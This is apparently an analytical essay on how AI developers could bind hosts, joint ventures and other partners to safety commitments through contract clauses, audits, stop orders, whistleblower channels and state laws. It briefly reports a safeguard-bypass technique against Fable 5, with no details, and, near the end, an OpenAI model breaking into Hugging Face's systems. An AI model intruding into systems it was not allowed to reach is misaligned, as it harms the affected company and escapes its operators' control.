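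Ownership rules can also restrict companies that haven't signed anything. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025), Anthropic barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places where it doesn't sell, such as China. A Chinese company therefore can't get access by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore. A joint venture in which such firms own exactly half falls outside the rule, however much influence they have over it.

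### Who monitors, and who can cut off access?

A developer often can't see whether a cloud partner's customers follow its usage policy. Amazon's documentation for Bedrock states that model developers have no access to customers' questions or the models' answers. Amazon screens for abuse with automated systems, can ask a customer to explain suspicious use, and can suspend access. Microsoft runs its own filters and abuse monitoring on Azure, and may exempt approved customers from human review of their conversations.

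Customers have good reasons to want this separation. The hospital in the data-protection example wouldn't want a model developer reading its patients' records. But the developer then relies on the platform to notice the fraudulent emails and report them. The platform also has limited information, because the software company may send thousands of shops' requests through one account. Only the software company can easily tell which shop wrote the emails, and it may not be checking.

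The power to cut off access follows the same chain. The software company can close the shop's account, and the platform can suspend the software company. The developer can ask the platform to act or, if its contract allows, withdraw the model from the platform. Withdrawal would also cut off thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong, so a developer is unlikely to do it over one shop. A useful contract would let the developer require the platform to suspend a single customer by a set deadline.

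A platform can also be stricter than the developer. Microsoft turned on its safety filter by default for customers using Meta's Llama 2. In 2025 it limited xAI's Grok 4 to a small trial on Azure, as Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025) reports. A platform has its own reputation to protect, so it has a reason to act even when no developer has asked it to.

Safety information passes down the chain more easily than control does. Microsoft gives Azure customers notes on what each OpenAI model can do, where it tends to fail and which uses it suits. Microsoft says these notes build on OpenAI's published documentation. A software company that reads them can't later claim ignorance of the model's limits.

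### A customer that wouldn't accept the terms

A powerful enough customer can refuse a developer's usage policy, as the Defense Department did in its dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Department refused any restriction on lawful use. After talks broke down in February 2026, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department soon afterwards.

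A supply-chain designation can bar contractors from using a supplier's products in their work for the Department, so the Department's refusal can extend to its contractors too. A defence manufacturer may have to stop using Claude on military contracts even if it was happy with Anthropic's policy.

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reviewed both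 decisions in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A safety clause that lets a developer suspend a customer for misuse depends on that ability, so government buyers could now cite the clause as a reason to choose another supplier.

The dispute shows that a developer can't count on keeping its usage policy intact when it negotiates with a customer it needs, especially when competitors are ready to take the work. It is weak evidence about ordinary customers, who can't blacklist a supplier and have less reason to fear being cut off.

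### Why a joint venture is a separate problem

The law treats a joint venture as a separate company from the developer, even if it uses the developer's name. The US Supreme Court applied the general rule in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about pollution at a chemical plant in Michigan. It held that a parent company isn't liable merely because it owns and controls the subsidiary that runs a plant, but it can be liable if it runs the plant itself.

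Suppose a developer and a bank each own half of a venture that builds chatbots for insurers. The developer's safety framework covers the developer's own conduct. The venture hasn't published a framework, and the bank never promised anything about AI safety. There are four main ways to bind the venture, and they differ in who can complain when it breaks the rules.

| Method | Who makes the promise | Who can enforce it |
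|---|---|---|
| The venture signs the commitment itself | The venture | The other party to the contract, or nobody if the commitment is only a published policy |
| The owners agree to make the venture comply | The developer and the bank, to each other | The other owner |
| The model licence sets conditions | The venture, to the developer | The developer, which can also withdraw the model |
| A government requires assurances | The venture, its owners or both | The government, or whoever the agreement names |

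A commitment binds a joint venture most clearly when the venture makes it in its own name, because its managers can't then argue that the rules were meant for someone else. The commitment also stays in force if an owner sells its share. But a venture that only publishes a policy can generally rewrite it later, as developers do with theirs.

An agreement between the owners can give the developer a veto over risky decisions, such as selling to a new kind of customer or weakening a filter. But both owners profit from the venture's sales, so they may be reluctant to sue each other if the chatbot is unsafe but selling well. The insurers may also never have seen the agreement.

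The model licence is usually the developer's strongest tool. A developer with only a tenth of the votes still has great influence if the product can't run without its model. The licence can require the venture to keep logs, report misuse, pass the usage policy on to insurers and stop serving any insurer that breaks it. However, the licence covers only that developer's model, so if the venture switches half its customers to a competitor's model, its conditions no longer apply to those customers. The developer also damages its own investment if it withdraws the model.

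### Assurances to governments: Microsoft and G42

The clearest example of government-backed assurances involves Microsoft's minority investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft announced the $1.5 billion investment in April 2024. Its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Azure. US officials had worried that advanced American technology might reach China through G42 because of the company's links there.

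Microsoft and G42 therefore made what Microsoft called a "first-of-its-kind" binding agreement, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments on security and responsible use. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 for breaking the agreement and enforce them through arbitration in London. Microsoft wouldn't need to rely on the Emirati courts, and could pursue G42's assets in other countries.

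The agreement solves two problems that defeat many flow-down clauses, because it binds the company that does the work and specifies both a penalty and where the duty can be enforced. The two governments have an interest in the result, and the US government can also put strong pressure on G42 by refusing export licences for the advanced chips its business needs.

The enforcement that Smith described still starts with Microsoft accusing its own partner. Microsoft has invested in G42 and wants to sell it cloud services, so it might reasonably prefer to settle the matter quietly. The public has learned about the terms mainly from Microsoft, and outsiders can't check how serious a violation must be to trigger enforcement or whether anyone inspects G42's systems. The assurances also grew out of fears about China. They are good evidence that a government can get a private company to accept security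 conditions, but weaker evidence that it would do so to address the risk of a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

TikTok's American joint venture, completed in January 2026, is a more public example. A US law had required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control or face a ban. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent, while the software company Oracle and two investment firms took 15 percent each. The venture said it would store American users' data with Oracle, retrain the algorithm that chooses their videos, and have outside experts audit its security. But Oracle is also the venture's security partner, so it helps to check a business that it partly owns and is paid to host.

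### An owner with half the votes or fewer

US anti-corruption law already sets out how much an owner must do when it doesn't control a venture. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 bans bribing foreign officials. It also requires companies with securities registered in the United States, and some others that report to the US securities regulator, to keep accurate books and maintain adequate internal accounting controls. These controls make it harder to disguise a bribe as, say, a consultant's fee.

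In 1988, Congress limited the accounting duty for a company that holds 50 percent or less of another firm's voting power. Under 15 U.S.C. 78m(b)(6), the company must "proceed in good faith to use its influence" to make the firm adopt proper controls, but only as far as is reasonable in its circumstances. Those circumstances include the size of its stake and the laws and business practices of the country where the firm operates. A company that demonstrates such efforts is conclusively presumed to have complied, even if the firm ignores it.

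For example, an oil company with 30 percent of a foreign drilling venture might propose an audit committee, ask for the accounts each quarter and vote against a manager who refuses to provide them. Even if the other owners outvote it every time, the company has met the accounting duty. The rule doesn't excuse a bribe that the company itself authorised.

A minority shareholding is a poor defence for a company that runs the business. BellSouth, an American telephone company, held less than half of a Nicaraguan operator that had paid a legislator's wife for lobbying. In a settlement announced in 2002, the US Securities and Exchange Commission said BellSouth had operational control and so could have made the operator comply. BellSouth paid a $150,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

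The same approach would suit AI ventures fairly well. An owner with a majority would have to make the venture meet the safety commitment, and one with half or less would have to try. The presumption of compliance is risky, because an owner could make a routine request every quarter, accept each refusal and keep collecting its share of the profits. Votes are also a poor measure of a developer's influence if it supplies the model, because it can also use its licence to influence the venture. A reasonable effort should include using both.

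### Two current ventures

OpenAI's Japanese joint venture with the technology investor SoftBank is exactly at the 50 percent ownership threshold. The companies announced in February 2025 that each would own half, and they launched the venture, SB OAI Japan, that November. It sells Crystal intelligence, a package of OpenAI's business products, to Japanese companies. SoftBank also promised to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's technology across its own group.

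The anti-corruption rule covers accounting controls, not AI safety, but if a similar rule existed for safety, both owners would only have to try to make the venture comply. An equal split can also lead to deadlock. If OpenAI wanted to stop serving a customer and SoftBank didn't, neither could outvote the other, and the outcome might depend on the model licence.

The companies have announced the venture's ownership, products and spending, but not whether it has adopted OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, who monitors its customers, or whether OpenAI can suspend a customer without SoftBank's consent. SoftBank is both OpenAI's partner in the venture and one of its largest investors, so a public dispute would hurt both companies.

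Ode, Anthropic's venture with Blackstone and other Wall Street firms, raises a different problem because it is growing by acquisition. A consultancy that Ode buys brings its own staff and clients, and contracts that Anthropic did not write. Its consultants may connect Claude to a client's payment system or customer records, where a mistake could do more damage than a wrong answer in a chat window. A safety term that named only Ode might not bind the consultancy, so the term would need to cover every company Ode controls, including those it buys later.

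Anthropic already has some protection, because its usage policy should apply wherever Ode's clients use Claude, and it checks major contracts against its Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic's own engineers help to build a client's system, Anthropic may also be answerable for what they do, just as a parent company can be when it runs its subsidiary's plant. But the public accounts of the venture describe its backers, purpose and first purchase, not which safety commitments it has accepted or what Anthropic could do if the venture broke them. The other owners are investment firms that buy and sell companies, so the terms would also need to remain binding after a sale.

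## Which AI safety commitments could be passed down, and how would the clause read?

A developer could pass down commitments to do practical tasks, such as guarding model weights, logging who accesses them, reporting incidents, keeping safeguards switched on and giving outside evaluators access. The developer would still have to make judgements itself, such as whether a model has become dangerous enough to need more protection. For example, a partner can promise to stop running a model when told to, but the developer has to decide when to give that instruction.

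### Sorting the commitments

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety framework must cover, and New York's RAISE Act lists almost the same ten. Partners could do part of the work on four of them: applying safeguards, having outsiders assess the risks, securing model weights and responding to incidents. The other six mostly concern the developer's own decisions and organisation, including how it sets danger thresholds, decides to release a model and revises the framework.

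A partner should promise only what it has the knowledge and control to do. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them, while the companies that adapt the models are often smaller and less technically capable. The venture that builds chatbots for insurers can keep a filter running and notice strange requests, but it probably can't test whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly argues that recording a company as the owner of a finished system doesn't by itself make it responsible for layers it can't control.

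Developers would also have to rewrite their commitments as tasks. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* cites research by Widder and Nafus (2023), who found that guidelines for responsible AI often assume centralised control, which doesn't match engineers' roles in a supply chain. A data-centre manager can't act on a promise to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, so the clause would need a specific rule, such as requiring two people to be present when anyone opens a machine.

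| Commitment | Partners that would carry it out | Evidence that they had |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights from theft | Host, and any firm that works on its machines | Break-in tests by outsiders, including physical ones, and a record of every drive removed |
| Log access to the weights | Host | Logs copied at once to storage that the host's staff can't edit |
| Report incidents | All partners | Times of discovery and notice, and the results of unannounced drills |
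| Keep safeguards switched on | Deployment partner or joint venture | The developer's own test requests, sent through the finished product |
| Look for misuse | Deployment partner or cloud platform | Samples of flagged conversations, with what the partner did about them |
| Keep harmful examples out of training data | Training contractor | Random samples of the data, with a record of who wrote each example |
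| Admit evaluators | Host, deployment partner or joint venture | The evaluators' own account of what they asked for and what they got |
| Stop when told | Host, deployment partner or joint venture | Usage records from a practice stop |

The table leaves out signed statements by the partner because they can be weak evidence, as LOGZONE's perfect score for its own security shows. Much of the other evidence costs money to produce or exposes something private, so a developer would have to save the most demanding checks for its most dangerous models.

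### A safety term that already follows the model

Anthropic has started attaching safety terms to its most capable models wherever another company offers them. Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2026), says Claude Fable 5.1 is a "Covered Model", subject to additional rules on data retention, safety review and access. AWS also says that customers had to opt into data sharing to use the earlier Fable 5 when it reached Amazon's Bedrock platform in June 2026. InfoQ (2026) reports that this meant sharing data with Anthropic, an exception to Bedrock's usual practice, and that it worried customers who had chosen Bedrock because their data stayed there.

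By September, AWS could keep customers' questions and Fable 5.1's answers in its own systems for human safety review, without sharing them with Anthropic, according to the launch text republished in HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. Eligible customers can use the model internally with no data retention until the end of 2026, and AWS planned to let them store the records in their own accounts later.

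The change is good evidence that a host can take over misuse monitoring from a developer. But the contract between Amazon and Anthropic isn't public, so the change doesn't show that Amazon owes Anthropic a careful review. Exemptions from data retention also limit review, because a reviewer can't go back over conversations that nobody kept.

### Stopping when told

A host has already carried out something close to a stop order. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would have to disable both models for all customers. It asked Amazon to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

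Amazon posted a status notice, copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), at 01:26 UTC on 13 June, four hours and five minutes after Anthropic received the directive. The notice doesn't prove that access had ended by then, but Amazon was evidently acting on the request the same evening. Amazon would have been obstructing a government order if it had refused, so the episode is weaker evidence of how fast a host would act if a developer cited only its own safety concerns.

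Service resumed on 1 July. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) relays Anthropic's account that Amazon researchers had reported the technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. A host with its own AI researchers may find faults that the developer missed.

Pausing development is harder to check than withdrawing a product, because the public can't see a training run. The companies that host the computing might be able to help. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these hosts act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers for AI regulation. It argues that hosts can already cut off a customer's computing power. Hosts could probably also use billing records and basic technical data to tell whether machines are training a model or serving users, and to estimate how much computation they have done.

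The simplest estimate of the computation performed multiplies the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the time they ran and the share of that speed they probably reached. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 30 days, would perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is a tenth of the threshold for a "frontier model" under the California and New York laws. If a developer had announced a pause and its rented chips kept up this pace, the host would have reason to ask what the developer was running.

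Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a determined developer could disguise its training or split it between hosts. A host also can't ordinarily confirm which safety tests a developer ran without looking at the developer's code and data. The host could therefore give useful evidence that training had stopped, but not that it had stopped soon enough.

### An illustrative clause

Published proposals for AI contracts already contain many of the necessary parts. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) recommends terms including audit rights, subcontracting, incident notice, record retention and remedies. Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and assistance needed. It also lets the EU's AI Office draft voluntary model terms, according to the summary in *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). Both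 the recommended terms and Article 25 are meant mainly for companies that depend on another company's AI system, rather than for a developer that wants other companies to protect its system.

The clause below is the author's own illustration, and no company is known to use it. "The Partner" is whichever firm signs it.

1. **Trigger.** This clause applies while the Partner stores, runs, adapts, tests or offers the Model, helps to train it, or can reach machines that hold its weights.
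2. **Standard.** The Partner must carry out the measures in the attached Schedule, dated 1 December 2026. The Developer may strengthen a measure on 90 days' notice, and must share any large extra cost. It may weaken a measure only if the independent reviewer named in the Schedule agrees in writing.
3. **Notice.** The Partner must notify the Developer within 24 hours of knowing, or having good reason to suspect, that someone has reached, copied or altered the weights without permission or switched off a required safeguard. It must send the notice directly to the address in the Schedule.
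4. **Audit.** Once a year, and after any serious incident, the Partner must admit an independent assessor whom the Developer chooses and pays. The assessor must report to both companies and keep other customers' information confidential.
5. **Stop order.** Within four hours of a written order that gives a safety reason, the Partner must stop running the Model or stop serving the customer named in the order. It must preserve its records and may restart only when the Developer agrees in writing.
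6. **Repetition.** The Partner must put this clause, including this paragraph 6, into its contract with every other firm, including its own subsidiaries, whose work meets the description in paragraph 1.
7. **Consequence.** If the Partner or a firm it has hired breaks this clause, the Partner must pay the sum in the Schedule and correct the problem within 14 days. If it doesn't correct the problem, the Developer may suspend its access to the Model or end the contract.

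Whether the clause applies depends on what a firm can access, because the firms around a host go by many names. The law firm A&O Shearman lists data-centre operators, equipment makers that resell chips, and importers among the companies behind a typical chip-rental service. A data-centre operator needs the clause because its staff have physical access to running machines. An importer doesn't need it if it handles the chips only before a model is loaded onto them, although the host should check the chips for tampering.

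The Schedule would differ for each type of partner, much as the General Services Administration's June draft had a companion clause for each role. A host's Schedule might cover opening machines and destroying old drives, and a joint venture's might cover filters and the customers it may serve. Neither would include danger thresholds, which remain the developer's responsibility.

The developer pays for the audit because social auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid. An appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers the same problem in audits of AI developers. An assessor paid by the developer might instead be too hard on the partner, so both companies receive the report and the partner can respond to it.

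The developer can limit a stop order to a single customer. It must give a safety reason for the order, because a partner would otherwise fear losing its product in a dispute over prices. A sudden stop can do harm, for example if a hospital relies on the model, so a sensible Schedule would name a replacement. In June, Bedrock customers could still use Anthropic's other models.

Paragraph 6 must be repeated in each lower-tier subcontract, like the defence cybersecurity clause. Because it mentions subsidiaries, it would also cover any consultancy that Ode buys later. Paragraph 7 makes the Partner responsible for the firms it hires, as the GDPR does. The payment is a fixed sum because a developer would struggle to prove how much a stolen model had cost it. The developer can always decide not to collect the payment.

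The clause can't change the parties' roles under legislation. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* notes that a contract can divide tasks and liability, but can't decide a company's legal status where the Act and the facts give it a different one. A joint venture that substantially modifies a high-risk system would become its provider even if the developer had promised to handle everything.

### How long could a warning take?

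Suppose the cloud company that hosts the model (first tier) rents its building from a data-centre operator (second tier), which hires a maintenance firm (third tier) to repair the machines. The maintenance firm discovers that a drive holding the model's weights is missing.

If each firm may take 72 hours to tell the one above it, the operator may not hear about a theft for 72 hours, the host for 144 and the developer for 216, or nine days. Until then, the developer can't investigate the theft or warn anyone about it.

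The state laws don't prevent this delay, because their deadlines start when the developer finds out about the incident. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

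The times in the table start when the maintenance firm discovers the incident. The table assumes that every firm uses all the time it has, that the laws cover the incident, and that the developer recognises the incident as soon as it hears of it.

| Notice arrangement | Developer hears by | New York report due by | California report due by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm tells the next within 72 hours | Day 9 | Day 12 | Day 24 |
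| Each firm tells the next within 24 hours | Day 3 | Day 6 | Day 18 |
| The firm that discovers the problem tells the developer within 24 hours | Day 1 | Day 4 | Day 16 |

Under the slowest arrangement, the developer could report to California more than three weeks after the drive went missing and still be on time. If the legal deadlines ran from the maintenance firm's discovery instead, New York's would pass six days before the developer heard that the drive was missing, and the developer would then have six days left to report to California. A court might sometimes treat a partner's knowledge as the developer's, but neither law contains such a rule.

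Both laws shorten the limit to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This period also starts when the developer itself discovers the incident.

The missing drive might not count as a reportable incident, because under both laws unauthorised access to model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A thief might keep the weights for months before using them, and the developer would generally have no duty under either law to report the theft until someone was hurt. The contract might then be the only thing that required the maintenance firm to tell anyone.

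Direct notice, as in paragraph 3 of the illustrative clause, avoids the delay because adding a tier adds no time. Defence subcontractors already report break-ins directly to the Department. However, a host may not want a maintenance firm to know whose model is on the machines. The firm could instead send reports to an address that automatically forwards each one to the right developer without naming it.

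Developers should also warn their partners about flaws. *AI Supply Chains* points out that when organisations communicate poorly, a flaw in one model update can spread to many products built on it. A deployment partner that has to report its own failures within a day could fairly ask the developer to notify it within a day of discovering that a safeguard doesn't work.

### Dated or changing standards

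A developer could bind its partners to its safety framework "as amended from time to time". It could then update their duties for new threats without renegotiating dozens of contracts, but it could also weaken all of those duties at once by editing a single document. The California and New York laws require a developer to publish a materially changed framework, and its reasons for the change, within 30 days. Neither requires anyone else to approve the change, so the partners' duties could shrink before the public learned of it.

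Binding partners to a dated text prevents this, but the text soon becomes outdated. When METR compared twelve developers' policies, it used version 2.2 of Anthropic's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, and both companies have since replaced them. A host bound to Anthropic's version 2.2 would still have to meet the ASL-3 security standard, with its disputed exclusion for "sophisticated insiders", while a host bound to the policy as amended would have stopped being bound by that detailed standard in February 2026. The Defense Department accepts a similar lag by keeping its contractors on an older version of the NIST standard.

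As a compromise, paragraph 2 of the illustrative clause lets the developer raise the standard alone but requires an outside reviewer's consent to lower it. The reviewer would have to decide whether a change, such as replacing a human check with an automated one, might raise or lower the standard. A useless measure could also stay in force for months while the reviewer considered it. That seems acceptable for weight security, because nobody can take back a stolen copy. Filters need a lighter process, since developers have to adjust them often. After the June suspension, for example, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

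A developer might also respond by promising less. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation, such as failing to follow its own framework. A developer whose framework promised equivalent security at every host would therefore have a strong reason to pass that duty down and check that hosts comply. But it could reduce its legal risk more cheaply by leaving hosts out of the framework.

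### Objections that hosts would raise

Hosts have good reason to want one standard for all their customers. Heim and colleagues observe that a large host spreads the cost of its security over many AI companies, all of which benefit. If five developers each wrote a different Schedule for the same five hosts, there would be 25 Schedules to negotiate. A technician might also have to follow five procedures for opening identical machines, which would make mistakes more likely.

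Developers would gain from a common standard too. ComplexDiscovery reports that Claude runs on infrastructure from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Akamai, and in xAI's Memphis data centre. The companies could agree on a shared Schedule for hosts and let each developer add a few measures for its most dangerous models. But they might settle on whatever the least secure large host already does, so a government body or independent security experts would need some say in the text.

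Secrecy is a harder problem. An assessor who inspects one developer's machines may see another customer's equipment, and a detailed report on a data centre's defences would be useful to a thief. Hosts also generally promise not to look at customers' data without permission, so they can't simply open a developer's files to prove that a safeguard is running.

Confidential computing may help with part of this. Some chips contain a sealed area that keeps code and data private and can give an outsider proof of selected facts about what is running there. A deployment partner might use this to prove that it was running an approved filter without revealing any customer's conversation. In 2024 Heim and colleagues cautioned that these techniques still needed full validation in real use. Someone would also still have to visit the site to check whether a technician had followed the rules for removing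 drives, because these techniques wouldn't show that.

Developers would be asking hosts to accept more scrutiny than most developers have promised to accept themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' commitments to outside audit and review. G42, Microsoft's partner in Abu Dhabi, scored highest, with 90 percent, because it promised annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic scored 75 percent because its reviews covered only whether it had followed its procedures, and OpenAI scored 50 percent. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored 10 percent. These scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, but a host could still reasonably ask why its security should be audited more strictly than the developer's.

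The most serious obstacle is that a developer may need its host more than the host needs it. The law firm BCLP describes access to vast computing power on workable terms as "existential" for frontier AI companies, and notes that negotiation alone can't undo a deep technical dependence. Resellers that supply government buyers face a similar problem when they try to pass terms up to a large developer. A developer that rents from several hosts has more bargaining power with each, but also has more copies of its weights to protect.

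A developer has the most influence before it signs, when hosts are competing for its business. Akamai reportedly has a seven-year, $1.8 billion deal with Anthropic. A safety term missing from a contract that long could be hard to add before the 2030s.

Financial ties also make a host's evidence harder to trust. Some hosts have invested in the developers they serve, and both companies profit if the models reach the market quickly. Heim and colleagues warn that companies this closely linked have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They recommend more outside scrutiny and suggest that a whistleblower scheme could help. The defence settlements support that suggestion, since most began with whistleblowers.

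## Who could enforce a safety clause against a partner?

Usually only the developer could enforce a safety clause against a partner, because the partner makes its promise only to the developer. The developer can also release the partner from the promise, decline to check compliance, or keep quiet about a breach that would embarrass it. State AI laws don't solve this problem, since they put duties on developers and not on the companies that host or sell their models. The False Claims Act is the US law most likely to apply to a partner, but only when the government is paying.

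Suppose a host has signed the illustrative clause, whose Schedule requires two people to be present whenever anyone opens a machine that holds the weights. The night shift is short-staffed, so technicians have been opening these machines alone for six months. As far as anyone knows, no weights are missing.

### How a developer can let a breach pass

Contract law lets a party give up a right that only it holds. The developer can waive the two-person rule in writing or by its conduct, for example if it learns about the night shift and keeps renting the machines without complaint. Many contracts provide that silence doesn't count as a waiver, but US courts often find that the parties have waived that term too. The two companies can also amend the rule, or settle a dispute over it and keep the settlement confidential.

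The developer may have good commercial reasons to do any of these. It may depend on the host for chips, and the host may be one of its investors. A lawsuit could also reveal that the security the developer had promised the public was missing for half a year, and a state attorney general might look into its safety framework. If the developer says nothing, it avoids all this unless somebody steals the weights. A strict public promise therefore gives a developer more reason to hide a breach as well as to prevent one.

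It is even easier for the developer not to inspect the host at all. Paragraph 4 of the illustrative clause requires the host to admit an assessor every year, but it doesn't require the developer to send one. Wal-Mart likewise had a right to inspect its suppliers' factories but no duty to do so.

The developer has its own reasons to care about a partner's security, because the model weights may be the most valuable thing it owns. Its interests differ more from the public's when a partner's breach makes money for both companies. For example, a deployment partner that loosens a filter on chemistry questions may sell more subscriptions, and the developer may receive a share of the revenue. Developers are therefore likely to enforce security terms more firmly than misuse terms, although the contracts are private and no public record confirms this.

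### What auditors could add

The host's internal auditors could find the problem most easily. They can compare door records with staff rosters without asking another company's permission, and would see one badge where there should be two. They can press for a second technician, but because they report to the host's management, they generally can't tell the developer unless the host agrees.

An outside firm that certifies the host's security could refuse the certificate, which would worry all the host's customers. However, the firm may be checking against a general standard that has no two-person rule. An assessor chosen by the developer would test that rule, but could only report its findings. If the report goes only to the developer and the host, the developer can still ignore a breach.

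Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. From 2028, it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Neither California nor New York requires this. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification.

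Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the audit concerns the developer's own compliance. If the developer's framework promised equivalent security at every host, the auditor would need evidence about the hosts, but the developer could show only what its hosting contracts entitled it to see. A developer that makes this promise should therefore get audit rights from its hosts before 2028.

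SB 315 also has rules on auditors' access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Publishing the results would make a quiet waiver harder if they were detailed enough to mention the night shift.

### Whistleblowers on the night shift

The partner's technicians already know about the breach, and one of them might well expose it, since most of the recent defence cybersecurity settlements began with whistleblowers. But California's SB 53 mainly protects people who work for the developer, so it may not protect the partner's technicians.

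Under the text published by FindLaw, a developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Nor may it retaliate against an employee who does so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's rules.

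Under SB 53, covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear exactly who falls in this group, but adds that all employees are protected when they report violations of SB 53. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the definition leaves out contractors, consultants and external auditors.

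The technician works for the host, so he isn't one of the developer's covered employees. The wider protection for reporting a violation may not help him either, because a host that breaks a private contract hasn't necessarily broken the law. He would need to know that the night shift was breaking a public promise made by the developer, and he may not know whose model is on the machines. SB 53 also gives him no share of any penalty.

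The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who work for a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers as well as its own employees, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. A safety clause could copy this by requiring the partner to let its staff report directly to an independent reviewer and barring it from punishing them for doing so.

### Could outsiders sue?

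The clause could make outsiders third-party beneficiaries with a right to enforce it. Giving that right to the general public would be of little use, because people can't see a data centre's rosters and would probably learn of a breach only after a theft had hurt someone. A named organisation that received every audit report would be much better placed. The unions that signed the Bangladesh Accord were in a similar position.

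The host itself promised to have two people at every machine, so the organisation would also be suing the company that made the promise. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart*, by contrast, one of the workers' claims failed because they sued the buyer over a promise its suppliers had made.

Third-party rights can stop a developer from waiving a breach, but only with careful drafting. Under the usual US rule, the two companies can change or cancel the beneficiary's right until the beneficiary relies on the promise, sues to enforce it, or accepts it at their request. This rule appears in section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law. The companies can also give up this power in the contract. The clause should therefore name the beneficiary and forbid the companies to waive or weaken the safety rule without its consent, and the beneficiary should countersign.

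A host would probably resist letting an outside organisation enforce the clause, since that organisation has no business relationship to protect and might sue over a trivial lapse. The companies could agree that the organisation may seek only an order to correct the problem, not damages. Such an order would still be enough to make the host add a second technician to the night shift, for example.

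| Who might act | What they could see | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Notices and audit reports, if it asks for them | Demand payment, suspend access, sue or waive the breach |
| Host's internal auditors | Rosters, door records and staff | Press management to correct it |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the contract opens to it | Report it or refuse a certificate |
| State attorney general | What the developer publishes or reports, and whatever an investigation finds | Seek a penalty from the developer |
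| Whistleblower | What happens on the shift | Tell an authority, or sue under the False Claims Act if government money is involved |
| Named beneficiary | Audit reports, if the clause provides for them | Sue the host and block a waiver |

Outsiders can sometimes use a safety law that only an attorney general can enforce. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the class action that followed. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking a California computer-fraud law and use SB 53 to argue that the model's autonomy is no defence. The same argument would be harder to make against a host, because its lawyers would reply that SB 53 doesn't apply to it.

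### Do the state laws reach partners?

The California, New York and Illinois laws share a basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and all three regulate the developer. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the state's RAISE Act defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model. A cloud company that only rents out machines, a contractor that labels data and a joint venture that sells access haven't trained the model in the ordinary sense. Some large cloud companies also train frontier models, but the laws regulate them only for those models, not for a customer's.

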